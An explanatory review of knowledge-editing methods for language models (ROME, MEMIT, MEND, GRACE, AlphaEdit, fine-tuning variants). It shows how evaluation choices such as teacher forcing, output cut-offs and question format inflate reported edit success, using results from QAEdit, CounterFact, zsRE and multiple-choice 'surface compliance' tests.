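# Edited facts in language models: how they hold up in new question formats and long texts

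## What it means to edit a fact, and how success is usually scored

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing a language model's answer about one fact while leaving the rest of its knowledge alone. A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The facts it can reproduce are stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and developers can't look one up and correct it as they could in a database. Some of these facts go out of date, and others were wrong when the model learned them. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. Retraining a large model to fix one name costs too much, so researchers have looked for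 ways to correct individual facts without retraining.

Most of this research writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in the city of, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and swaps the object:

$$(s, r, o) \rightarrow (s, r, o^*)$$

Here $o$ is the original fact, Paris, and $o^*$ is the edited fact, for which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) chose Rome in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. Later papers have repeatedly reused this example.

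Nobody can hand a model a triple, though. Models take text, so an experimenter has to turn the subject and relation into a prompt, usually a cloze prompt (a sentence with a gap at the end) such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", and then check the continuation. That prompt is one of endlessly many texts in which the tower's location matters. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, call the set of inputs that an edit ought to affect its scope. If $f$ is the original model and $f_e$ the edited one, they want

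$$f_e(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is out of scope} \end{cases}$$

where $y_e$ is the new answer. This works well for rewordings of the original prompt. It fits other inputs badly. The right answer to "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" is now Italy, not Rome, and an article about the tower has no single right answer at all.

### How researchers make an edit

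Locate-and-edit methods start from a hypothesis about where the network stores a fact. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT models to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one such block as a lookup table that takes an internal code for "Eiffel Tower" and returns properties of the tower. ROME computes a small change to one weight matrix so that the same code retrieves a property that leads the model to output "Rome". MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit, a later refinement, restricts the change to directions that should leave other stored facts undisturbed.

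Fine-tuning is a cruder method, in which the developer continues training the model on the new sentence until the model produces it. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, training on a single example tends to overfit. The model may learn only to recite the sentence, or may start giving the new answer to unrelated questions. Variants therefore limit training to one layer, cap how far each weight may move, or train only a small set of added matrices (LoRA). Synthetic document fine-tuning instead trains the model on many generated documents, all written as if the tower were in Rome.

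A third approach is to train a separate network to do the editing. The best-known example is MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues. It starts with the gradient, the change to the weights that one step of ordinary fine-tuning on "Rome" would make, and transforms it into a more targeted change. The editor learns this transformation from a large set of practice edits. Its training loss penalizes failures to give the new answer to a reworded question, and also penalizes changes in the model's predictions on an unrelated input. The gradient for a large weight matrix would normally be too big for another network to process, but for a single token it factors into two vectors, and MEND works on those instead. Training the editor takes hours or days, but each edit then takes a fraction of a second.

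Some editing methods store edits in an added memory and leave the model's original weights unchanged. GRACE stores edits in a codebook. When the model's internal state on a new prompt is close enough to a stored entry, an adaptor substitutes the stored value at one layer. WISE keeps new knowledge in a side memory, and a routing step determines for each prompt whether to use it. With either method, if a question about an edited fact is not similar enough to the stored edit, the model answers from its original weights.

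In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in Rome"), before the question, and leaves the model itself unchanged. One version, IKE, adds worked examples that show the model when to apply a new fact and when to ignore it. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version with the fact alone. In-context editing is arguably not editing, since the change disappears with the prompt, but it is a useful comparison because the new fact is available to the model and any failure must come from how the model uses it.

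Evaluators usually make one edit, test the model, and undo the edit before making the next. In sequential editing, which *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate scenario, they leave every edit in place as they add more. This is closer to how a developer would maintain a real model, and it is a harder test because each edit must still work after later ones are made.

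### The four usual scores

Efficacy (some papers call it reliability) is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the very prompt that specified the edit. Yao and colleagues write it as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{\arg\max_y f_e(y \mid x_e) = y_e\right\}\right]$$

An edit counts as a success if the model's most likely answer $y$ to the edit prompt $x_e$ is the new answer $y_e$, and the score is the fraction of edits that succeed. For example, the model must continue "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". Meng and colleagues also use a more lenient test, in which the edited model only needs to give "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". A model that most likely continues with "Milan" would fail the strict test but could pass the lenient one.

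Generalization is the same measurement on rewordings of the prompt. It is based on Meng and colleagues' distinction between knowing a fact and repeating words by rote, since knowledge should survive a change of phrasing. Their rewording for the tower example is "To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to", which requires a little more than recognizing a synonym. Many test sets use less demanding rewordings, produced by translating a question into another language and back (back-translation). Yao and colleagues object that the results often differ from the original only in minor wording.

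Locality, or specificity, is the share of out-of-scope prompts on which the edited model answers as it did before. The score depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator picks. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, illustrate it with an edit about Superman's fictional universe and an unrelated question about baseball's home run record, which only a broadly damaging edit would affect. Meng and colleagues test subjects that shared the old object. After an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, "Louvre Museum is located in the city of" should still lead to "Paris", so an edit that raises the probability of "Rome" everywhere will fail. Huang and colleagues keep the edited subject and change the relation, which for the tower would mean asking about its architect. Yao and colleagues put the edited sentence directly before the neighbouring prompt as a distraction,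 so the model has just read "Rome" when it has to place the Louvre.

Portability covers facts that follow from the edit. Yao and colleagues introduced the score under this name with three tests. The first replaces the subject with an alias, such as "la tour Eiffel" (but not "the Iron Lady of Paris", which gives away the old location). The second reverses the relation. The third asks a question that needs one more step, such as "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?", to which the answer should now be Italy. This last test is fair only if the model already connects Rome with Italy, so they first discarded questions for which the model could not supply the connecting fact. Huang and colleagues use chains of up to six steps.

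Reversal does not work for the edit that puts the tower in Rome, as Yao and colleagues note, because "What is in Rome?" has thousands of right answers. They tested reversal only on relations such as spouse and parent. If an edit makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, for example, the obvious reversed question is "Who is the son of Babur?"

It is unclear which related facts should change after an edit, at least when the edit is false. Suppose a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The Champ de Mars, the park at the foot of the tower, might have moved too, or it might still be in Paris without a tower. It is also unclear whether the tower was still built for the Paris exhibition of 1889. Whoever writes the test has to decide which facts should change (portability) and which should stay the same (locality).

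Papers define "portability" and "generalization" differently, so two generalization scores may measure quite different things. Yao and colleagues count reversed questions as portability, while Huang and colleagues count them as generalization, along with yes/no and multiple-choice questions. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) uses portability only for one-step inferences.

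The standard versions of all four scores look only at the next few tokens after a short prompt, as Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) note in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*. Many evaluators also use teacher forcing, which means they feed the model the correct earlier words of an answer while they check each later one.

### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the edits come from two datasets. One is zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, which Levy, Seo and colleagues introduced in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017). Their goal was to extract facts from text, not to edit models, and they treated the task as question answering, with questions that crowd workers wrote for each relation. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2018) describes an original item as an entity, a relation, a question template such as "Where was XXX born?" and a Wikipedia sentence that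 may or may not contain the answer.

Editing researchers kept the questions and added rewordings, new answers and unrelated questions for scoring. In the version Mitchell and colleagues describe, the rewordings come from back-translation and the new answers from the top-ranked guesses of a small question-answering model, so that they are at least plausible. The unrelated questions often come from a different collection, Natural Questions. In a typical example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) edits the answer to "What programming language was used to write OpenCV?" and tests the edit with "What is the language of OpenCV?"

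Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they found zsRE not sensitive enough to damage from edits. Its unrelated questions are chosen at random, so they seldom reveal damage, which is most likely to affect subjects close to the edited one. They also cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that existing benchmarks often tested new answers that were already likely before the edit. CounterFact has 21,919 records. In each, the new object is false and starts with a low probability compared with the true one. A record typically includes two rewordings and ten neighbouring prompts about other subjects with the same original object, which the researchers found by querying Wikidata.

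CounterFact also contains open-ended prompts that rely on the fact indirectly, like "Where can I eat lunch near the Eiffel Tower?" Meng and colleagues score the model's responses by comparing their word frequencies with those of Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property. This was an early attempt to evaluate more than the next word, but a text can share vocabulary with articles about Rome and still contradict itself about where the tower is.

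Both datasets are still standard. Efficacy on such tests is often above 95%. For example, the method in *ALOE* (2026) scored between 95.5% and 99.9% on every combination of model and dataset in its main comparison.

### Correcting an error and installing a falsehood

The practical reason for editing is to make models more accurate. Huang and colleagues use a real case in which a model names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, and the edit should change the answer to Jakub Pachocki. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome makes the model less accurate, as does every edit in CounterFact.

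Researchers install false facts because this makes it easier to tell whether the edit caused the model's answer. No model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome on its own, so if it does so after the edit, the edit is responsible. With true facts this is less certain. Huang and colleagues object that common datasets, including zsRE, do not check whether the model had the answer wrong before the edit, so part of a good score may reflect what the model already knew. For their own benchmark, they kept only questions that the specific model being edited had answered incorrectly.

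False edits make for a cleaner experiment, but the results may not apply to real corrections. A model's training text contains a lot of material that ties the Eiffel Tower to Paris, the Seine and France, all of which conflicts with a false edit about its location. A correction about a recent appointment may conflict with much less. So if an edited model goes back to placing the tower in Paris, that doesn't mean a model updated to name Pachocki would go back to naming Sutskever under the same test. Because of this difference, Rosati and colleagues make both kinds of edit on zsRE, one from false to true and one from true to false.

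### One fact in seven formats

Standard tests mostly use cloze prompts and short questions, but few people use a language model to complete factual sentences. They ask it to check, write or plan something, and the same edited fact can come up in any of these tasks.

| Format | Example | What a successful edit looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze prompt | "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" | The next word is "Rome" |
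| Short question | "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" | The answer is "Rome" |
| Yes/no question | "Is the Eiffel Tower in Rome?" | "Yes", and "No" if the question names Paris |
| Multiple choice | The short question with the options Paris, Rome and "not sure" | The model picks Rome |
| Article | A request for an article on the tower that covers its city, country and architect | The tower is in Rome, and in Italy, from beginning to end |
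| Conversation | The short question, followed by a user who insists that the answer is wrong | The model keeps to Rome |
| Task | A request to plan a weekend trip from Berlin to see the tower | The train or flight goes to Rome |

These formats require different things of the model. For a cloze prompt or a short question, it has to produce the city in a word or two. A multiple-choice question lists both Paris and Rome, so the model only has to choose between them. An article runs to hundreds of words, and each new sentence has to be consistent with the earlier ones. In a conversation, the other speaker may challenge the model's answer, and Huang and colleagues do so for up to ten turns. In the travel request, the user never asks where the tower is, so the edit shows only in how the model uses the fact.

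Jacques Thibodeau's 2022 post *But is it really in Rome?* raised doubts about ROME, and Yao and colleagues cite it as a reason for measuring portability. Their score tests implied facts, but mostly through short questions. It remains unclear which other formats an edit carries over to when it succeeds on the sentence that specified it.

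## Letting the edited model write its own answer

The smallest change of format is to keep the question and let the model write the whole answer by itself. An efficacy score computed with teacher forcing doesn't measure this, because the evaluator gives the model the preceding tokens of the correct answer as it predicts each new one.

### Teacher forcing on a three-word answer

Take the question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" The target answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and for simplicity each word counts as one token. Suppose an edit has failed to install this answer, and the model would still begin with "Albert". A teacher-forced test then goes like this:

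1. The evaluator feeds in the question. The model's top choice for the next word is "Albert", which is wrong.
2. The evaluator throws "Albert" away and feeds in the question followed by "Wilhelm". The model's top choice is now "Conrad", which is right.
3. The evaluator feeds in the question followed by "Wilhelm Conrad". The top choice is "Röntgen", which is right.

The model gets two of the three words right, a score of 0.67, although its answer to a user would have named Albert Einstein as the winner. In free-running generation (most papers call this "autoregressive decoding"), "Albert" goes back into the input, "Einstein" follows, and the score is zero.

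*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* writes the two procedures as

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v \; p_\theta(v \mid x, y^*_{<j}) \qquad \text{(teacher forcing)}$$

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_v \; p_\theta(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j}) \qquad \text{(free-running)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the target answer and $\hat{y}_j$ the model's choice for word $j$. The only difference is whose earlier words the model sees.

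Many answers are easy to finish once the first words are given. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that after "Massachusetts" a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. They tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 zsRE questions, and its own answer disagreed with the dataset's on 67% of them. It never produced the dataset's answer to these questions in full, yet it got 37.6% of the tokens right under teacher forcing. Where its answer agreed with the dataset's, the teacher-forced score was 40.6%. A model can therefore score about 40% on answers that disagree with its own, and in this test the score was only three points higher when they agreed.

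If the model's top choice is right at every position under teacher forcing, though, the model will produce exactly the same answer on its own when it always writes its top choice. From the same prompt, the two procedures can therefore disagree only about answers that the model gets at least partly wrong, and they can't disagree about one-token answers. Teacher forcing always hides what the model would write after the answer, because the test ends at the last target word.

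### Four choices in every test

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) breaks any test of an edit into four choices and compares the usual setting for each with a more realistic one.

1. **Prompt.** The usual test repeats the bare question from the edit, word for word. The realistic one puts an instruction first ("Please answer the question") and labels the question and the space for the answer.
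2. **Generation.** The usual test uses teacher forcing, the realistic one free-running generation.
3. **Cut.** The usual test stops reading at the length of the target answer. In the realistic one the model writes until it produces a stopping signal, such as a period, a line break or the token that ends a text.
4. **Marking.** The usual score is the share of tokens that match the target. In the realistic test another language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question, the target and the response, and marks the response correct or incorrect.

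Teacher forcing and cutting off the output at the target's length both require the right answer in advance, which a user asking a question doesn't have.

Every method of marking the answers has flaws. Exact matching rejects "MIT" when the expected answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A judge model can accept both, but Gu and colleagues object that most target answers in editing datasets have fewer than five tokens, and that judging such short texts introduces its own bias.

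### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit to provide a realistic set of edits. It has 19,249 questions from three existing collections: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which locate-and-edit methods need, and wrote a reworded version of the question. The researchers tested each model only on the questions it had answered wrongly before the edit, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model, so these edits correct errors, whereas those in CounterFact insert false facts.

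The paper tests six methods: FT-M (a fine-tuning variant), MEND, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE and a repaired version of ROME. It applies them to Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, one edit at a time. Across methods and models, the average success rate on QAEdit was 95.6% under the usual scoring and 38.9% under the realistic scoring. The 38.5% in the paper's abstract is the average for Llama-2-7b-chat alone.

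The new questions account for only a small part of the drop. When Yang and colleagues applied the realistic scoring to the old datasets, the average fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

Scores also varied widely around the average. On Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M reached 61.1%, ROME 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while MEND reached 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. ROME reached 69.1% on Llama-3-8b. The usual scoring had put all of these above 90%, so it did not distinguish the methods that work more than half the time from GRACE, which hardly works.

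### Where the score goes

To find out which of the four choices matters most, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time on Llama-3-8b, with 3,000 QAEdit questions. These are the scores when an instruction precedes the question:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.412 |
| Free-running, cut at the target's length, share of matching tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
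| Free-running, cut at the target's length, judge model | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 | 0.003 |
| Free-running until the model stops, judge model | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 | 0.000 |

ROME scores 0.985 on the bare question and 0.930 with the instruction added. The score drops by another 0.079 when the model writes its own words, and then by 0.068 when a judge, which gives no credit for half an answer, replaces token matching. It drops by a further 0.227, more than in the other three steps together, when the evaluator stops cutting the output at the target's length.

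For FT-M, MEMIT and WISE, this last step also causes the largest drop in score. The drop is even larger without the instruction. Given only the question, FT-M scores 1.000 both with teacher forcing and when a judge marks its free writing, cut to the target's length. When it can keep writing past that length, it scores 0.202.

So most of the loss comes from what the model writes after the correct answer. The paper's abstract calls teacher forcing a key problem, and its introduction lists teacher forcing and the cut together as the main causes of inflated scores. The two can be separated, though it is reasonable to treat them as one problem because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the output. When an evaluator drops teacher forcing but keeps the cut, ROME's score falls by only 8 points.

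These two failures need different fixes. A model that writes the right name and then keeps writing has learned the edit at least well enough to produce the name, while a model that begins with the wrong name has not learned it.

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of extra text. Some models repeat the answer ("Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen"). Others add irrelevant text. When asked about the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, a model gives the target answer, Mary Kom, and then discusses her boxing. Others add an error, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge is instructed to count a repeated answer as wrong, although it would hardly mislead a reader. Yang and colleagues don't report how many failures are of each kind, so it is unclear how much of the 0.227 is misinformation rather than repetition or irrelevant text.

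The edited model probably produces this clutter because the edit never teaches it to stop. FT-M, for instance, trains only on the tokens of the target answer, not on the token that should follow them.

An edited model can also revert to the original fact as it continues writing. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a judge model to score responses from 0 to 5, and gives an example that scored 0. Responding to a two-step question, the edited model first states the edited fact, then retracts it and answers from the original fact. A test that checks only the start of the response would miss the retraction.

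### Why GRACE fails after an instruction

GRACE has a different weakness in that it fails when the instruction is added. On the bare question, it scores 0.998 with teacher forcing and 0.992 when the edited model writes freely and a judge marks the output at the target's length. With the instruction before the question, the judged score drops to 0.003.

The cause is almost certainly GRACE's codebook lookup, which depends on the model's internal state. Repeating the question word for word produces the same state as the edit did, so the lookup succeeds. Adding an instruction and a pair of labels moves the state too far from the stored one, so the model answers from its original weights. Those weights gave the wrong answer before the edit, which is why the question was in the test.

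In this situation, GRACE still gets about four tokens in ten right under teacher forcing (a score of 0.412), even though the edit has practically no effect. This is close to the 37.6% that Liu and colleagues measured on facts their model didn't know, and it is a useful baseline for interpreting other teacher-forced scores.

The same narrowness gives GRACE a perfect locality score. An editor that almost never intervenes can't damage unrelated answers.

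### A thousand edits in a row

All of these results come from single edits. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another and tested the model at the end. Under realistic scoring on QAEdit, average success fell to 9.3%. They describe this as the average without FT-M, but the numbers in their table give 9.3% only when FT-M is included. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other five methods averaged about 3%. With ROME, each of the three models answered one question in a thousand correctly.

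ROME's teacher-forced score after 1,000 edits was also low, between 0.034 and 0.114, so the scoring method does not explain the difference here. The edits had damaged each other and the model. Average locality was 21.3%, which means that most answers to unrelated questions had changed too. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch scored high initially but lost most of that score as later batches were added, and the later batches were also less successful.

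Making many edits at once helps some methods. MEMIT did best with all its edits in a single batch, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Even so, neither method reached 30% after 1,000 edits at any batch size Yang and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8b.

In other set-ups, the usual scores don't reveal a model's collapse at all. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method, using published settings. Three of the five fell to chance-level accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality scores showed no problem.

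### A more probable answer that the model never writes

Some tests don't measure which words the model would choose. The lenient version of efficacy, for example, only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, even if both probabilities are tiny.

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares this test with a strict one based on generated text, in which the model's first 50 tokens must include the new answer and not the old one. With 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEND succeeded on 51.5% by probability and 1.8% by generated text. IKE, the in-context method, scored 68.8% and 0.4%. EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, scored 57.7% and 0.1% on zsRE.

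MEND's 51.5% is about what a coin toss would give, as are its probability scores on rewordings (49.3%) and neighbouring facts (50.1%). The most natural reading is that 1,000 edits had wrecked the model, and that comparing two probabilities can't distinguish this from a half-successful edit.

IKE's low score needs another explanation, because IKE doesn't change the model's weights. It scored 0.4%, below the unedited model's 1.3% on the same test. Stating a fact in the prompt shouldn't make a model less likely to write it, so the result may come more from the set-up, or from the ban on mentioning the old answer, than from in-context editing in general. The strict rule can be satisfied, since MEMIT scored 90.9% under it.

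The ban on the old answer catches real reversions. Given "Melilla is a part of the continent of", one edited model continued with "Europe" but then described Melilla as the northernmost city in Africa, which was the original answer. However, it also rejects some texts that don't contradict the edit. Another model gave Jalil Lespert's mother tongue as Dutch, as the edit required, but the edit was counted as a failure because the model added that he had a good understanding of French, the original answer.

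### Free-running scores of newer editors

Several papers since Yang and colleagues report free-running results, but their tests are quite different. *EtCon* (2025) makes Yang and colleagues' design harder by telling the model to reason step by step before it answers. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* allows 50 tokens of output for ordinary chat models and 1,024 for reasoning models. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, which introduced the editor GLIME, allows 16 tokens and accepts any output that contains the answer. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) read the output up to the first period or line break and require an exact match, ignoring details such as capitals and articles.

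| Test | Prompt | Output that counts | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Instruction, then question | Until the model stops | Judge model accepts it |
| *EtCon* | Instruction to reason step by step, then question | Until the model stops | Judge model accepts it |
| Park and colleagues | Edit prompt | First 50 tokens | New answer appears, old one doesn't |
| GLIME | Question in the model's chat format | First 16 tokens | New answer appears |
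| Jeong and colleagues | Edit prompt | First sentence or line, at most 32 tokens | Exact match |

The same output can pass one of these tests and fail another. One model received 1,000 edits with WISE, including one that changed the film director Frank R. Strayer's citizenship to Canadian. When asked about his citizenship, the model repeated "Canada" five times. This answer passes GLIME's test, but Yang and colleagues' judge would reject it as a repetition. The model also answered "Canada" when asked who founded the Tudor dynasty.

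GLIME trains on each new fact together with samples of earlier edits. It also trains on general examples of better and worse responses, to keep the model's writing intact. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and MQuAKE, a dataset of edits with multi-step questions, it scored 0.937 with teacher forcing and 0.830 free-running. When GPT-4o judged the free-running responses for meaning, the score was 0.775. AlphaEdit fell further, from 0.912 to 0.604. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 0.986 to 0.201.

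The difference between teacher forcing and real generation can't be the main cause of AlphaEdit's drop on Qwen, although the paper presents it as the cause. A teacher-forced score of 0.986 means that nearly every answer was right at every position, so the model would write those answers correctly by itself from the same prompt. The prompt apparently changed, since the free-running test adds the model's chat format, which was absent when the edit was made. AlphaEdit's results on reworded questions support this explanation. It scored 0.369 on them with teacher forcing and 0.389 free-running, so in the chat format the model did better on a reworded question than on the sentence that specified the edit. Much of the apparent generation failure therefore comes from the edit not carrying over from one prompt format to another.

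Recent fine-tuning methods perform very well on the edited prompt. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) introduced LocFT-BF, which trains one part of the network in several passes over the whole set of edits, in shuffled batches, instead of finishing one fact before starting the next. KLOD keeps this procedure but changes the training objective. It stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a threshold, and it penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all the other words.

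Jeong and colleagues compared these methods on 500 CounterFact items after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with free-running generation:

| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 66.6% | 52.2% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| OVERTONE (another fine-tuning method) | 99.6% | 56.4% |
| KLOD, threshold 0.85 | 99.6% | 48.0% |
| KLOD, threshold 1.0 | 99.6% | 61.6% |

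A score of 99.6% after 3,000 edits is far from the collapse that Yang and colleagues saw after 1,000. The model also almost always stopped where it should within the sentence, since an exact match allows no extra words before the period. The test doesn't score later sentences, so it can't detect whether the model reverts to the original fact there.

The larger problem is that the fine-tuning methods score 38 to 52 points lower on reworded prompts than on the edited prompt. KLOD's teacher-forced scores with the lower threshold show the same gap on all 3,000 edits (99.7% against 47.4%). Reply length doesn't affect those scores, so the gap is not just a result of exact matching, which could miss right answers when a reworded prompt draws a longer reply. The model can write the new fact unaided when given the edited prompt, but about half the time it fails to do so when the prompt is reworded.

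Raising KLOD's threshold narrows the gap but lowers the average score on five general-ability benchmarks from 60.8 to 57.7. The model edited with LocFT-BF reproduced its edits almost perfectly, but it also changed nearly all its answers about neighbouring subjects. Its locality score on CounterFact was 1.9%, compared with 44.8% for KLOD with the lower threshold.

On zsRE the gap looks much smaller. KLOD scored 99.9% on the edited questions and 86.9% on rewordings, both with teacher forcing. This may be partly because zsRE's rewordings stay close to the original question. The scoring also contributes, since the unedited model already got 25.3% on those rewordings, compared with 1.2% on CounterFact's.

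## Choosing an answer instead of writing one

Picking an answer from a list should be easier than writing one, just as people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. A model that writes "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is should therefore be able to pick Rome from a list.

If the list also contains Paris, though, the model reads the original answer just before it responds. A cloze prompt never mentions Paris, so an edit only has to make "Rome" the most probable next word. Here the model also has to answer with a letter, and while the edit raised the probability of "Rome" after a question about the tower, it did not directly change the probability of "B". To answer "B", the model has to match the location it now associates with the tower to one of the options, then give that option's letter. An edit that only makes the tower's name trigger the word "Rome" could pass every cloze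 test and be useless here.

Guessing also produces more correct answers on multiple-choice questions than in free writing. A model that picks letters at random gets about half of two-option questions right, so a multiple-choice score means little without the unedited model's score on the same questions.

### Surface compliance

Gu and colleagues tested whether an edited model chooses its original answer or the new one. They took questions from zsRE and recorded the answers of an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For example, when asked who discovered 14 Irene, the model answered "Aubert". They then edited the answer to John Russell Hind, who discovered the asteroid in 1851. They gave the edited model the same question with "Aubert" as option A and "John Russell Hind" as option B, and told it to reply with the letter only. A three-option version adds "I am uncertain / not sure" as option C, which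 the model may choose if it is truly uncertain.

The researchers wanted questions that the model would answer consistently. They had it write short passages supporting its answer, then read them and answer again, and kept only the questions for which the answer stayed the same. This is a weak filter, because a model that has just read a passage about Aubert's discovery will probably answer "Aubert". The passage it wrote describes 14 Irene, an asteroid, as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years. At least some of the original facts are therefore inventions that the model repeats when prompted, and most of the edits are corrections.

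Gu and colleagues made 1,000 such edits with each of three methods, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to produce its weight changes, and UltraEdit computes them without training an editor. Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when the edited model writes the new answer in free-running generation, scored by exact match, but does not select it from the list.

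| Model | Writes the new answer | Picks the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit raised the share of new answers the model wrote by 54 percentage points, but the share it picked by only 8. UltraEdit's gains were 40 and 4 points. After either edit, the model still usually didn't pick the new answer when the old one was next to it. AlphaEdit's gains were 60 points for writing and 46 for picking.

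Comparing probabilities would not have predicted this. Gu and colleagues also measured how much more probable the new answer had become than the old one, as a difference of logarithms:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \log P(\text{new} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{old} \mid \text{question})$$

RLEdit's average margin was 8.17, which makes the new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old one if the logarithms are natural. UltraEdit's was 2.95, or about 19 times. So an edited model can give the new answer a much higher probability than the old one when it has only the question, and still choose the old one from a list. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the old answer stayed more probable on average after UltraEdit's edits (a margin of −7.28), and the model wrote the new answer for only 23.3% of them.

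The two columns of the table are averages, so they don't show how many individual edits are cases of surface compliance. If a model writes the new answer for a share $w$ of the edits and picks it for a share $c$, the share it writes but doesn't pick must lie between $\max(0, w - c)$ and $\min(w, 1 - c)$. That is between 31% and 58% of all edits for RLEdit, between 21% and 58.5% for UltraEdit, and between zero and 21% for AlphaEdit. Even with an average gap of zero, a model could therefore write but not pick the new answer for a fair number of edits, if it picks but doesn't write it for equally many others.

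The choice of layers to change may partly explain the difference. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, while RLEdit and UltraEdit changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. An early change leaves more layers in which the model can use the new fact to compare options, whereas a late one may mostly affect the words the model produces. Gu and colleagues didn't test this, and the methods differ in many other ways.

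### Two options or three?

It is unclear which version of the test produced the percentages above, because the table in Gu and colleagues' paper doesn't specify it and their text appears to contradict the table. They write that models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit picked the new answer less often than the unedited model and chose "uncertain" much more often. In the table, models edited with either method picked the new answer more often than the unedited model.

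The table may report the two-option test while the text describes the three-option test, which would resolve the contradiction. In the check of option order, the unedited model picked the new answer 38% to 41% of the time with two options and 50% to 51% of the time with three. The table's 33.7% is much closer to the two-option result. It is still odd that adding an "uncertain" option should make the model pick the new answer more often. The three-option prompt has an extra line of instructions, which may have caused this.

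Gu and colleagues call it "surface failure" when the model picks the new answer but doesn't write it, the reverse of surface compliance. Their appendix says that experiments which don't separate the two groups used only cases of surface failure. By that definition, the model would have picked the new answer in all of those cases, so the remark can't be literally true. If they mean edits whose new answer the model failed to write, the two columns of the table describe different sets of edits, and one can't be subtracted from the other. The unedited model's 18.1% is also puzzling, since the researchers selected questions on which its answer differed from the new one. A change of prompt between the two steps could account for it.

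These problems cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on whether it exists. In both versions of the test, AlphaEdit made the model much more likely to choose the new answer, while RLEdit and UltraEdit had little effect.

### What AlphaEdit's success costs

AlphaEdit's result shows that changing weights doesn't inevitably cause surface compliance. But AlphaEdit's edits disturbed other knowledge more than the other two methods' edits did. Gu and colleagues measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answers to unrelated questions had moved. The average shift was 6.32 for AlphaEdit, 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit. A shift of 6.32 means that the probability of the original answer rose or fell by a factor of about 550.

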